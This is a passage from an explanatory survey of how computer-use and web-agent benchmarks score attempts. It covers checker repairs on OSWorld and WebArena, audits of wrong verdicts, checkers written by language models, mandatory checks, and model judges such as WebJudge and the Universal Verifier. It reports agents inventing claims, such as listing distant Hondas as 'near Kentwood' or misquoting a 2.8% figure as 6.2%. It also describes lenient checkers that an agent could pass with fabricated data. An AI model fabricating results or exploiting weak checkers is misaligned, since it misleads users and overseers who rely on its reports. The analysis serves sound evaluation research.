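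XLANG Lab published new scores for many agents but didn't compare error rates before and after the repairs, so the best evidence of their effect comes from later audits of the repaired version. About 21% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's recorded failures were wrong, as were 10 of the 57 recorded failures that Dong and colleagues sampled. Most of those errors came from valid solutions that the checker's author hadn't foreseen. People eventually notice a dead web page, but a new kind of solution may appear only when a new agent tries it. The extra tolerance doesn't seem to have let in many wrong passes, judging by Cui and colleagues' reading.

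The repairs also make scores harder to compare over time. XLANG Lab says it changes instructions only as a last resort, but according to Epoch AI the July update affected most of them, and the team has changed about another 10% since. Most people still call the benchmark just OSWorld. If an agent scores higher than its predecessor did a year earlier, some of the gain may come from the repairs, especially if the older agent wasn't retested.

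### Repairing WebArena

*WebArena Verified* (2025) kept WebArena's websites and re-audited all 812 tasks. It corrected misaligned checks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced substring matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer. For tasks that change something on a site, the new checks verify the change in the backend.

ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the documentation for the released software, shows how this works on a request for the monthly number of successful orders from January to May 2023:

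1. The agent returns a structured answer. It states what kind of task it performed (retrieving information, changing something or navigating), whether it succeeded, and a list of months and counts.
2. The software also keeps a network trace, a record of the requests that the browser sent and the responses it received.
3. The checker converts values to a standard form, so that "Jan" becomes "january" and 12 becomes 12.0.
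4. It compares the converted list with the expected one. Other tasks also require particular requests in the network trace.

The checker uses no model judge, so the same record always gets the same score. Because it reads saved files, anyone can rescore old attempts after a correction without rerunning the agent. This avoids one of the problems that OSWorld's repairs created.

The new format also catches some wrong passes. In an example from ServiceNow, the user asks for data, and the agent opens the right page but never reports what is on it. The original checker looked only at the page and passed the agent. The new one fails it because the agent labeled its work as navigation and supplied no data. However, an agent that does the task but labels it incorrectly presumably now fails too. ServiceNow argues that current models rarely have trouble with structured answers, which seems fair, but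 choosing the right label is a different skill from producing valid syntax.

*WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false negatives (successful runs marked as failures) for the one baseline agent it tested. This could mean that the false negative rate fell by 11 percentage points, or that the number of false negatives fell by 11%. The second would be a modest improvement, removing about two of every 20 false negatives. The effect may differ for other agents, which may give the kinds of answer that the old checker rejected more or less often.

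### Private corrections

XLANG Lab complains that people who find a fault in a benchmark often repair their own copy and don't report it, since reporting brings them no benefit. Scores published under the same benchmark name then come from different tests. *Surfer 2* (2025), which introduces an agent for web, desktop and phone tasks, does disclose its changes to WebArena. Its developers corrected errors in the benchmark's reference data and spelling, and replaced the string comparisons with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. They also reported a score of 67.4% without the manual corrections, which was still above the previous record. But a language model did the string comparisons in that run too, so the score and the previous record still came from different checkers.

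*ScopeAct* (2026) identifies five AndroidWorld task templates for which the official checker rejects valid results. In one, the task is to set the screen to maximum brightness, and the checker accepts only a stored value of 255, although the phone displays 100% for any value from 249 up. In another, the requested file name already ends in .m4a, and the checker adds the ending again. Correcting all five templates affected agents unevenly, changing between 0 and 12 of each method's 348 outcomes. The paper's own agent gained 6 successes, or 1.7 percentage points, and a competing agent, Minitap, gained 12, or 3.4 points. Correcting five templates could therefore reverse the ranking of two agents that are less than two points apart.

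### The complaints about OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* reports that, before release, its developers looked for correct solutions that would lose points. If the range of valid answers was limited, they made the check more tolerant. Otherwise, they tightened the instruction or removed the task. But in September 2026, Shi and colleagues objected to task 010's single comparison and to task 018's rejection of slightly different routes.

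These objections concern only two of the 108 tasks. Shi and colleagues chose the two as illustrations, in an article that also promotes their company's way of building verifiers, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. If Shi and colleagues are right about task 018, the search before release missed a case, but that doesn't show how many others it missed.

The maintainers do correct tasks. A contributor's activity log on Hugging Face, which hosts the task files, lists edits with titles such as "Improve OSWorld V2 task evaluators and instructions". The edit titles don't include task numbers, so tasks 010 and 018 may or may not have been edited. In a talk about *OSWorld 2.0* published the day after Shi and colleagues' article, the lead author, Mengqi Yuan, explained how the team cross-checks tasks and awards partial credit, but didn't mention either complaint.

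Such faults will matter more as agents improve, because when there are fewer real failures, the same faulty checkers account for a larger share of the FAIL verdicts. The best agent in the original paper completed 20.6% of the tasks, but by early September Claude Fable 5.1 had passed 45%.

### Why the audits disagree

Two of the audits measured nearly the same thing. Among failed attempts on OSWorld-Verified, Dong and colleagues found checker errors in 8 of 57 (14%), and Cui and colleagues in about 34 of 159 (21%). Chance alone could explain the gap, since the 95% interval for the smaller sample runs from about 7% to 25%. Differences between the agents could also explain it. Dong and colleagues combined results from three agents, and the UI-TARS results show that the share of checker errors is much lower when an agent is weak.

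Deliberately selecting which verdicts to review can also raise the measured error rate. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) tests a model judge that picks the best of several attempts at a task. On 35 OSWorld tasks, the judge picked an attempt that the official script had marked as failed. Human reviewers sided with the judge in 23 of these cases, which raised its measured accuracy from 78.4% to 92.8%. About two thirds of the reviewed FAIL verdicts were therefore wrong, three times the share that Cui and colleagues found. This higher share is expected because a competent judge had already picked these attempts as likely successes, so it should not be read as an error rate for OSWorld's scripts.

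Many reviews can correct a score in only one direction. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), which uses a reduced version of WebArena, reviewers reread every failure and change it to a success if there is evidence that the agent met the requirements. They give the state of the environment priority over screenshots and never let the agent's own account override either. But they don't apply these rules to passes in the same way, so the corrected score can only go up. The corrections in *ScopeAct* can also only raise scores, because an attempt counts as successful if either the old check or the new one accepts it. On a benchmark like WebArena, where the checklist study found inflated scores, correcting only the failures could make the final score less accurate.

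How benchmarks rank can depend on whether broken tasks count as errors. Five of the 23 AssistantBench failures came from obstacles such as dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls, and none came from the checker. AssistantBench therefore ties with WebArena for the worst record in the sample if broken tasks count, but with WorkArena for the best if only checker errors do. An estimate of what an agent can do should exclude both kinds of failure, but anyone repairing the benchmark has to count them separately, because improving the checker doesn't remove obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

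## Checkers written by language models

A benchmark with a few hundred tasks needs a few hundred checkers, which people can write and repair by hand, but reinforcement learning needs far more. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of 32,112 computer tasks, each with its own checker. OSWorld's developers spent two hours per task writing and examining checks. At that rate, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to produce the checkers for CUA-Gym. Wang and colleagues had language models write them instead. Each accepted task cost about $0.43, three quarters of which went to running virtual machines.

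Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALECUA*, point out that verifiers are easy to obtain for mathematics and programming problems, while a computer task starts with only an environment and an instruction. Many tasks are also useless for GRPO because the agent always passes or always fails them, and which tasks are useful changes as the agent improves. Lv and colleagues' pipeline produced more than 24,000 tasks with checkers, but they class fewer than 3,000 of these as high-quality material for reinforcement learning.

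### How CUA-Gym produces a checker

1. A language model writes the instruction, together with a description of the starting state and the correct outcome.
2. An agent called the Generator writes two scripts. One builds the starting state on a virtual machine, and the other builds a finished reference solution on a second machine.
3. Another agent, the Discriminator, writes the checker. It can read the task and inspect the state of both machines, but it can't see the Generator's scripts.
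4. The pipeline runs the checker on both machines. The reference solution must score exactly 1.0 and the starting state exactly 0.0. Both scripts must run without errors, and the checker must avoid certain forbidden patterns, such as giving points for a file's existence without looking inside it.
5. If any condition fails, the Discriminator writes feedback and the Generator revises its scripts. After five failed rounds, the pipeline discards the task.

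Wang and colleagues assign construction and checker-writing to separate agents because an agent that does both tends to write a checker that retraces its own construction steps instead of testing whether the task is done. The two agents still aren't fully independent, because both run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and may misread an instruction in the same way.

In one task, the user wants two named scenarios, Optimistic and Pessimistic, stored in a workbook. The Generator's first reference solution gave both scenarios the pessimistic values. The checker scored it 0.65, the Discriminator reported which values were wrong, and the corrected solution scored 1.0.

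Tasks that survive this loop go through two more filters. First, models from several families vote on whether each task is clear, feasible and hard to cheat. This vote removed about 3,100 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts each remaining task several times, and the filter removed another 1,278 tasks that it never solved or solved too easily. The checker and a model judge both score these attempts, and if their average scores differ too much, the task goes back to the Discriminator.

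These trial runs readily expose a checker that rejects everything. A checker that is too lenient is harder to spot, because the attempts appear to succeed and the judge is given only the final screenshot. The filters also don't measure how often the accepted checkers are wrong. Training results provide some indirect evidence of their accuracy. After training on 10,858 of the tasks, the smaller of two agents rose from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified. The rewards must have carried useful information, but an agent can improve even if a fair number of its rewards are wrong.

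Lv and colleagues have one model review the instruction and the checker's logic. Another does a "dry run" in a live environment to see whether the goal is reachable and whether the checker scores the result correctly. The dry run has an advantage over a scripted reference solution, because a file written by a script can differ from one saved by the application. For example, Wang and colleagues warn their agents that the Python library they use for spreadsheets stores formulas without calculating their values.

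### A checker that accepts invented numbers

Wang and colleagues print several accepted checkers in full, including one for a task about expenses. The agent must copy 50 expenses in six currencies from a PDF into a spreadsheet and recompute each dollar amount with a formula. It must then mark discrepancies in yellow and add a summary sheet with a pie chart. The checker gives full marks for:

- 45 to 55 rows of data, with at least six of eight expected headers (0.20)
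- at least 45 formulas that contain a multiplication sign (0.15)
- at least 45 formulas that contain ABS, the absolute-value function (0.15)
- exactly six yellow rows (0.20)
- a summary sheet with the six currency codes and at least five SUMIFS formulas (0.15)
- a pie chart (0.15)

None of these checks compares an amount with the PDF. An agent could invent all 50 expenses, colour any six rows yellow and still score 1.0.

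The checker still meets CUA-Gym's conditions, because the reference workbook has all the listed features and the starting state has no workbook. Those two tests cover only finished and untouched states, while agents usually leave something in between. A checker can pass both tests while ignoring most of what the user asked for.

### How OpenComputer repairs its checkers

*OpenComputer* builds its checkers from shared parts. For each of 33 applications, an agent writes an average of 17.7 functions that read the application's state through its files, databases or programming interfaces. The agent tests these functions on the real application with cases that should pass and cases that should fail. The checker for each of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks combines an average of 6.9 checks.

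Tests that an agent writes for its own code can share the code's mistaken assumptions, so *OpenComputer* adds a second stage that uses real attempts:

1. A capable agent attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks per application, and the system stores the final state of each attempt.
2. A model evaluator studies the trajectory and the final state, and judges each requirement separately.
3. The checker judges the same requirements on the same final state.
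4. A comparison step lists the disagreements and traces each one to its cause.
5. If the checker was at fault, a model may rewrite its code, the inspection functions or their documentation. It may not change the task, the attempt or the expected result.
6. The revised checker runs on the stored state again, for up to three rounds of repair.

One of these tasks uses darktable, a photo editor. The agent had to import three images, give them star ratings and attach the tag "batch_processed" to each. The evaluator found all ten requirements satisfied, but the checker failed the four that involved the tag. It looked for the tag's definition in a database file called library.db, while the current version of darktable keeps it in data.db. The query produced an error, which the checker treated as proof that the tag didn't exist. Once the query was repaired to read data.db, all ten checks passed.

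The evaluator and the checker disagreed at least once on 159 of 450 such tasks. The checker was found to be at fault in 76 of these, or about one in six of all the tasks, even though the underlying functions had already passed their tests. The repair step fixed 68 of the 76, 47 of them in the first round. On a separate set of 120 human-labelled attempts, the checkers' agreement with the labels rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

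The human labels are the better evidence, because a "fixed" checker is one that now agrees with the evaluator, and the evaluator can be wrong too. The method also misses any mistake that the evaluator and the checker share. For example, if neither compares the expenses with the PDF, both will accept the invented ones.

### One wrong number in 38 documents

Shi and colleagues changed the most important number in 38 documents from tasks in Scale AI's training data for office work. These tasks cover fields such as finance, law and engineering, where one such error can make a document worthless. The checkers came from a set of 603 written by coding models, and all 603 had given their reference answers the full score of 1.0.

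None of the 38 checkers failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five gave it 1.0. The other 13 detected the wrong number but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%. If the 38 are typical of the 603, it is unlikely that more than about 8% of the checkers would have failed such a document.

How bad this is depends on how the score is used. If only a perfect score counts as a pass, as in OSWorld 2.0's binary completion, the 13 checkers that detected the error would reject the document and the other 25 would pass it. If the score is used directly as the training reward, all 38 checkers would give the agent at least 89% of the maximum for a document that nobody should use.

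The corruption test is a form of mutation testing, which software engineers have used since the 1970s to evaluate their tests. They put a small fault into a working program and check whether the tests fail. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, a 2026 paper on testing the software around agents, cites evidence from 2014 that detecting planted faults correlates with detecting real ones. The 2026 paper also mentions the main complication, which is that some planted changes don't affect the program's behavior, so the tests should still pass.

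*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) applies the method on a much larger scale, to generated workflows that pass data between several applications. It planted 17,857 errors in 417 candidate workflows. The checkers caught 31% of them, and comparing the run's outcome with the reference caught another 36%. Neither caught the remaining 33%, some of which may have been harmless.

A likely cause, according to the paper, is that 76 of the 135 accepted final checkers referred only to values computed during the run. Such a checker might confirm that the total in an email matches the total in a spreadsheet. If the agent puts the same wrong total in both, the checker passes the work. Comparing both with a known correct total would catch the error.

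### Weights and mandatory checks

When a check fails, a weighted score falls by that check's share of the weight, however important the fact it tests. In Shi and colleagues' test, getting the most important number in the document wrong lowered the score by 0.4%. If that error caused only one check to fail, that check carried 1/250 of the weight.

CUA-Gym has similar cases. In one task, the agent makes a slide deck from a poll in which customers and staff voted on ten possible features. The checker gives 0.0125 points for each feature's correct vote total, so a deck with the wrong total for the winning feature can score 0.9875 out of 1.

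A mandatory check, which Shi and colleagues call a hard gate, prevents this:

gated score = weighted score if every mandatory check passes, otherwise 0

Suppose a checker for a financial memo has 20 equally weighted checks, one of which tests the annual profit. Three attempts might score as follows:

| Attempt | Weighted score | Score if the profit check is mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong profit, everything else correct | 0.95 | 0 |
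| Correct profit, three formatting faults | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Correct profit, eight minor faults | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With plain weights, the memo with the wrong profit gets the highest reward. If these three attempts form a GRPO group, their mean reward is 0.80 and the wrong memo has the largest advantage (+0.15 before dividing by the standard deviation), so training would make the actions that led to it more likely. With the mandatory check, the mean is 0.48, the wrong memo's advantage falls to −0.48, and the memo with three formatting faults has the largest advantage, +0.37. The remaining checks still give the better of the two usable memos a higher reward, which a plain pass-or-fail verdict wouldn't do.

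Making checks mandatory would have fixed the 13 checkers that detected the corrupted number, but the other 25 needed a new or stricter check first. A mandatory check also does more harm when it wrongly fails a correct answer. If a profit check rejects "$1.2 million" because it accepts only "1,200,000", the agent loses 0.05 under plain weights and the whole reward if the check is mandatory. It therefore makes sense to reserve mandatory checks for the few facts that would ruin the result if wrong, and to test those checks most carefully.

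### Four test cases for any checker

Together, these pipelines suggest four cases to run before using a checker:

| Test case | Expected score | Errors it detects |
|---|---|---|
| A correct solution | 1 | Wrong fails caused by bugs |
| A different correct solution | 1 | Wrong fails caused by narrow criteria |
| The untouched starting state | 0 | Credit for what was already there |
| A solution with one planted error | 0 if the error is fatal, otherwise below 1 | Wrong passes caused by missing or underweighted checks |

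The correct solution should come from someone other than the checker's author. Otherwise, the same wrong answer key can produce both a wrong solution and a checker that accepts it.

A different correct solution matters because a checker may recognise only the method used in the reference solution. In one of CUA-Gym's spreadsheet tasks, the agent must use the TEXT function to pad employee numbers to five digits. The checker searches each formula for the literal characters 00000. An agent that used =TEXT(A2,REPT("0",5)) throughout would get the same result but score only 0.30. Attempts by several different agents are a good source of such alternatives, provided somebody confirms they are correct.

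Running a checker on the untouched starting state shows whether it rewards an agent for doing nothing. Some checkers did, giving blank templates and unedited files scores above 80%. CUA-Gym excludes such checkers by requiring the starting state to score 0.0.

A planted error works best when it is small and everything else stays correct. Deleting a whole table would probably trip several checks, so the test would reveal little about any one of them. Changing one number to another plausible one shows whether the checker tests that number. Repeating this for each requirement shows which ones the checker does not test. Once a reference solution exists, each test requires only editing a copy and rerunning the checker.

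Planted errors can also include unwanted side effects. One CUA-Gym task asks the agent to move six files from the desktop into folders. The checker confirms that each file is in its new folder and no longer on the desktop, so an agent that copies the files without removing the originals gets no credit. The checker catches this mistake only because someone anticipated it.

In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use six synthetic websites whose databases they control. They save the database before and after each attempt and compute every row that changed, so unexpected damage, such as a deletion, shows up even if nobody wrote a check for it. A language model then decides whether the changed rows match what the user asked for, so the verdict is only as reliable as that model's judgement. For tasks that only ask for information, the researchers prepare the correct answer in advance.

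## How model judges read a trajectory

A model judge does not need a separate program for each task or access to a website's database, so the same judge can work on live websites, phone apps and desktop programs. The task is difficult because a trajectory can contain over a hundred screenshots, and the verdict may depend on a single number in one of them. Judges differ mainly in how they find such details and get the model to read them correctly.

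### Judges that make one call

The judges of 2024 reached their verdict from a single set of evidence, without first sorting it. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, introduced a web agent and 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Most of the tasks have no fixed answer for a checker to compare with. The WebVoyager judge gives GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots. He and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 300 tasks:

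| Screenshots shown to the judge | Agreement with humans | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last two | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last three | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 85.3% | 0.70 |

More evidence clearly helped, but the agent could take at most 15 steps, so even a full trajectory was short. He et al. also tried three models as both agent and judge, and each judge gave the highest success rate to the agent running on the same model. For example, the Claude 3 Opus agent's success rate was 61.6% when Claude 3 Opus was the judge and 52.8% when GPT-4V was.

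In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mostly gave their judge the instruction, the list of actions and only the last screenshot. Adding earlier screenshots hadn't improved the verdicts in their first experiments, probably because models at the time handled long inputs badly. One version of the judge sends the screenshot straight to GPT-4V. In another, a small vision model describes the screenshot, and a language model judges from the description. They didn't give the vision model the instruction, because when they did, it tended to describe things that were relevant to the task but weren't on the screen.

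On WebArena, Pan and colleagues' three better judges matched the official checker on 74% to 82% of attempts. The agent passed only about 16% of the tasks, so a judge that always returned FAIL would have matched the checker about 84% of the time. The verdicts were still informative, since using them to decide when the agent should try again raised its success rate by up to 29% in relative terms. In a sample of wrong verdicts, Pan and colleagues traced at least half to faulty reasoning. They traced only 5% to 10% to misread or missing screen content, but each verdict used just one screenshot, so there was little to misread.

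### How WebJudge selects its evidence

By 2025, trajectories had become too long for both designs. OpenAI's web agent Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots for one task. The last screenshot might not show decisive steps, and the full set was too much for the judge to process. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) proposed WebJudge, which selects screenshots before judging the trajectory. They built it for Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

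1. A model lists the task's key points, meaning the requirements that the instruction states explicitly.
2. For each screenshot, the model writes a description and rates from 1 to 5 how relevant the image is to completing the task. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher.
3. The model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, and returns success or failure.

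Across six agents, WebJudge agreed with human annotators on 85.7% of attempts when it ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. With the same model, agreement was 78.7% for the WebVoyager judge and 79.5% for the last-screenshot judge. The older judges agreed with humans less as Operator's trajectories grew longer, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high up to about 80 steps.

Xue and colleagues leave the agent's final answer out of what their judge sees, because some agents don't give one and others make things up. One agent, asked for Nissans and Hondas near Kentwood, Michigan, listed Hondas in Wisconsin and California and described them as near Kentwood. A judge that relies on such an answer will pass the attempt, and Xue and colleagues blame this for many of the WebVoyager judge's false positives.

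A judge that doesn't see the agent's answer, however, can't tell whether the user received what the agent found. An annotator for Rosset and colleagues described an agent that opened the right page on the New York transit authority's website and picked out the Brooklyn maps it had been asked for, but never gave the user the list. WebJudge would probably pass this agent, because the screenshots and actions look right.

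WebJudge's prompt also contains rules about how the agent does the task. If the user wants items under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, the attempt fails, which is sensible because the filter hides valid results. But if the task uses a word such as "cheapest", the agent must use the website's sort function. The original prompt makes an exception when the page already shows every item. The version for other benchmarks omits it, so an agent that reads all the prices and picks the lowest could fail despite choosing the right item.

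Such rules may be one reason WebJudge is strict on AgentRewardBench, the public collection of web-agent trajectories. With o4-mini, its precision was 82.0% but its recall was only 47.8%, so it marked more than half of the successful attempts as failures. With GPT-4o, the same design had 73.7% precision and 71.2% recall. A judge's strictness depends heavily on the model that runs it, even with the same prompt.

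*StructAgent* (2026) evaluates a web agent with a WebJudge-style judge running on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and tests the judge on 150 human-labelled examples. The judge agreed with the human labels on 129, wrongly passed 7 and wrongly failed 14. The paper lists these errors as 4.7% "false positives" and 9.3% "false negatives", but both are shares of all 150 examples, so they can't be compared with an FPR or an FNR.

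### The Universal Verifier, line by line

WebJudge rates a screenshot's relevance to the whole task and then sends everything it has selected to one final call. The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase published in April 2026, gathers evidence separately for each requirement. In one of their examples, the user asks for the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and wants the agent to buy it on Amazon. The verifier then works as follows:

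1. **Write the rubric.** A model writes the criteria from the instruction alone, without seeing the trajectory. Here there are three: identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the "critical point", the step that would commit the user to paying.
2. **Rate the screenshots.** The model scores every screenshot against every criterion, on a scale that runs up to 10. The result is a matrix with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion. In the example, screenshot 9 gets 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the other two criteria, while the last screenshot gets 10 for the purchase.
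3. **Select evidence for each criterion.** The program keeps the highest-rated screenshots in each column, up to a set number such as five. In a tie, the later screenshot wins because it probably shows the current state. If a criterion has a screenshot rated above 7, the program drops earlier ones rated below 5.
4. **Read the evidence.** The model examines each selected screenshot and writes down what it shows about the criterion.
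5. **Settle the conditions.** Some criteria apply only under certain circumstances, such as buying non-organic blueberries if there are no organic ones. The evidence now shows which of them count.
6. **Check the rubric against reality.** The model compares the rubric's assumptions with the evidence. A product may turn out to be discontinued, for instance. This stage also uses a score based only on the agent's actions and text.
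7. **Rescore with screenshots.** The model scores the whole rubric again using the visual evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot takes precedence.
8. **Look for side effects.** A separate pass looks for lasting changes that the user didn't request and the rubric didn't anticipate. It produces the final process score.
9. **Decide the outcome.** The model judges whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and returns PASS or FAIL.
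10. **Diagnose failures.** The model locates each failure in the trajectory and assigns it one of 24 error types.

The user in the example said "buy", so an agent that stops before payment follows the verifier's safety policy more than the literal request. If the user hasn't explicitly given permission to pay, an agent that stops there can still pass on both process and outcome.

Scoring a trajectory both with and without screenshots helps the verifier detect invented claims. When the scoring model sees the screenshots, it may supply support for a claim that the agent never had. A claim that seems sound in only one of the two passes should be checked more closely. In one attempt, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, although the research abstract on its screen gave 2.8%, an error that a person skimming the trajectory could easily miss.

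The verifier fails an agent that contradicts the screenshots, states something without any basis, or doesn't look at enough evidence. For example, an agent asked for the top hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference fails if it checks only one of the conference's two divisions. But an agent may report that a business has no online booking if none of the pages it visited offer any, unless such booking is commonly known to exist.

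A judge needs a separate pass to look for side effects, because a rubric can't list everything that might go wrong. One user wanted to compare two shops' delivery times for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. An unrequested action like this nearly always makes the agent fail on outcome, but takes only some points off its process score.

For a trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier made 65 calls. Of these, 47 were relevance ratings, which a smaller model can handle in parallel. Developers can also run steps 7 to 9 several times and take the median process score and the majority outcome.

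### How rubrics go wrong

Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone accounted for about half of the verifier's gain in kappa during development. A bad criterion changes both the points and the evidence the verifier looks for. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available. When the researchers need a yes-or-no process label, they count a score of 0.8 or more as a success.

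A phantom criterion asks for something the user never requested. It adds to the denominator, and an agent that did only what it was told earns nothing for it. One task is to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite this Saturday, and then to find songs on Spotify by any of the performers. An earlier version of the verifier and the improved one scored the same attempt:

| Criterion | Earlier rubric | Improved rubric |
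|---|---|---|
| Event details | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ticket information | 0/1 | not included |
| Link to the event | 0/1 | not included |
| List of performers | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Search for an artist on Spotify | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Song titles | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Links to Spotify | 0/1 | not included |
| Total | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Removing three phantom criteria changed the verdict from failure to success. The improved rubric still contains some. It requires the agent to name all the performers and list three to five songs for each artist searched, while the user asked only for songs by any of the performers. This agent happened to meet both requirements, but another that named one performer and two songs might have lost points for a good answer.

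Criteria can also depend on one another, so a rubric can penalize one mistake several times. In another task, the agent must list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the one with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake, but Kirkpatrick is one letter longer. Suppose the rubric gives 3 points for the list, 2 for the right name and 3 for finding the net worth. If the wrong name also cancels the last 3 points, the agent scores 3/8, the same as one that stopped after listing the members. The Universal Verifier judges each step by the information the agent had at that point. The agent found the net worth of the person it had picked, so it would score 6/8. The outcome is still FAIL, because the user gets the wrong person's net worth.

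Conditional criteria, which count only when their condition holds, deal with a related problem. In one task, a user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on certain dates, or to be told that there are no flights. The rubric gives 2 points for the search, 7 for establishing whether flights exist and 4 for the seat price. Flights did exist, and the agent scored 10 out of 13, with full points on the first two criteria and 1 point for the price. If there had been no flights, the price criterion would have dropped out and a truthful report could have scored 9 out of 9. Without the condition, the same report would have scored 9 out of 13, or 0.69, and counted as a process failure.

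Writing the rubric before seeing the trajectory also keeps the model from choosing criteria that the agent has already met, which it tended to do when early versions wrote and scored the rubric in a single call. But a rubric written without knowledge of the website can rest on wrong assumptions, which is why the verifier needs its reality check. The verifier in *VeriCUA* instead builds its rubric after inspecting the environment or the recording.

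### Few wrong passes, many missed successes

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B. Their own annotators labelled 140 attempts, and annotators working for Browserbase labelled 106 from Online-Mind2Web. To find out how much the underlying model matters, the researchers also ran the two older judges on GPT-5.2, the model behind the Universal Verifier. For outcome verdicts, they found:

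| Judge and model | FPR (140) | FNR (140) | Kappa (140) | FPR (106) | FNR (106) | Kappa (106) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

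The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed attempt, but it fails nearly a third of the successful ones. The reported rates imply that about 81 of the 140 attempts succeeded and that the verifier rejected about 26 of those. A benchmark that used these verdicts would put the agent's success rate at about 40% instead of 58%. Someone collecting training examples may accept losing some successful attempts, because new ones can replace them.

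A low FPR also doesn't guarantee that most passes are correct. The reported rates imply that only about 18 of the 106 attempts succeeded. The verifier passed about 12 of those and about 7 failures, so roughly a third of its passes were wrong. With so few successes, the FNR of 0.31 is also imprecise, since it reflects only five or six wrongly rejected attempts.

Both sets probably favour the Universal Verifier. Its designer used the 140 attempts to improve it. For the other set, the table uses labels that annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Against the labels they gave beforehand, the verifier's FNR was 0.62 and its kappa was 0.39, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57. So the claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other holds only for the later labels.

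Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier's advantage comes from its design, because GPT-5.2 improved the older judges only modestly. This is mostly convincing. On the 140 attempts, the Universal Verifier reached a kappa of 0.53 with GPT-4o, while the WebVoyager judge reached 0.31 with the same model. With o4-mini, the Universal Verifier reached 0.59 and WebJudge reached 0.44. But on the 106 attempts, GPT-5.2 nearly tripled the WebVoyager judge's kappa, and that judge's Youden's J was 0.54, close to the Universal Verifier's 0.61.

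The near-zero FPR also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier passed 36% of the failed attempts among the 140. In another comparison, several models scored the same rubrics, which GPT-5.2 had written. GPT-5.2 passed none of the 59 failures but missed about 23 successes. GPT-5.1 passed about 7 failures and missed 11 successes, which gave it a higher kappa (0.74 against 0.68). A developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding failed attempts would still prefer GPT-5.2.

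### Can an agent design the verifier?

The Universal Verifier consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. One researcher developed it over three weeks and 32 experiments, raising its agreement with the human labels from almost none to a kappa of about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues then gave the job to Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It had to raise kappa without raising the FPR, and the system automatically undid any change that broke this rule. A second agent checked that Claude Code wasn't copying test examples into the prompts.

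In one experiment, the researchers deleted all the prompts but left the agent the code and a description of their design principles. The agent worked through its experiments in about a day and levelled off at a kappa of about 0.55. Rosset and colleagues call this 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time, although 0.55 is closer to 80% of the expert's 0.7. The agent also didn't start from scratch, since the code and principles already contained much of the design.

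The expert noticed that the verifier was failing attempts over minor faults, such as a computer-use agent inferring without proof that most courses on the learning site Coursera can be audited for free. The expert used cases like this to write a general rule for separating minor faults from critical ones, and rules of this kind brought large gains. The agent working on the verifier mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual cases. It may have been cautious partly because, under the experiment's rules, a major redesign would have been undone if it added even one false positive.

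In another experiment, the agent started from the expert's best version and improved on it. Its most useful change was to pass the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome. If the score was 95% or more, the model had to name a specific critical problem before it could return FAIL.

How much the agent gained is uncertain, because kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across runs with identical prompts. The agent once rejected a set of changes because kappa had fallen, then reran the unchanged verifier and found that its earlier score had been high by chance. It tried the same changes again and kept them. A person or an agent tuning a verifier on 140 attempts can easily mistake such noise for progress.

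### Finding the decisive screenshot and reading it

Choosing better evidence helps only if the model reads it correctly. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates localization, which is finding the screenshot that settles the verdict, from extraction, which is reading the decisive detail in it.

To test extraction without requiring localization, they took 123 of the 278 labelled trajectories in their benchmark, each of which could be judged from a single screenshot, and always included that screenshot in the input. They then added either other screenshots from the same trajectory or noise images that took up as much space. The judge was CUAJudge, which reads many screenshots in one call. It ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

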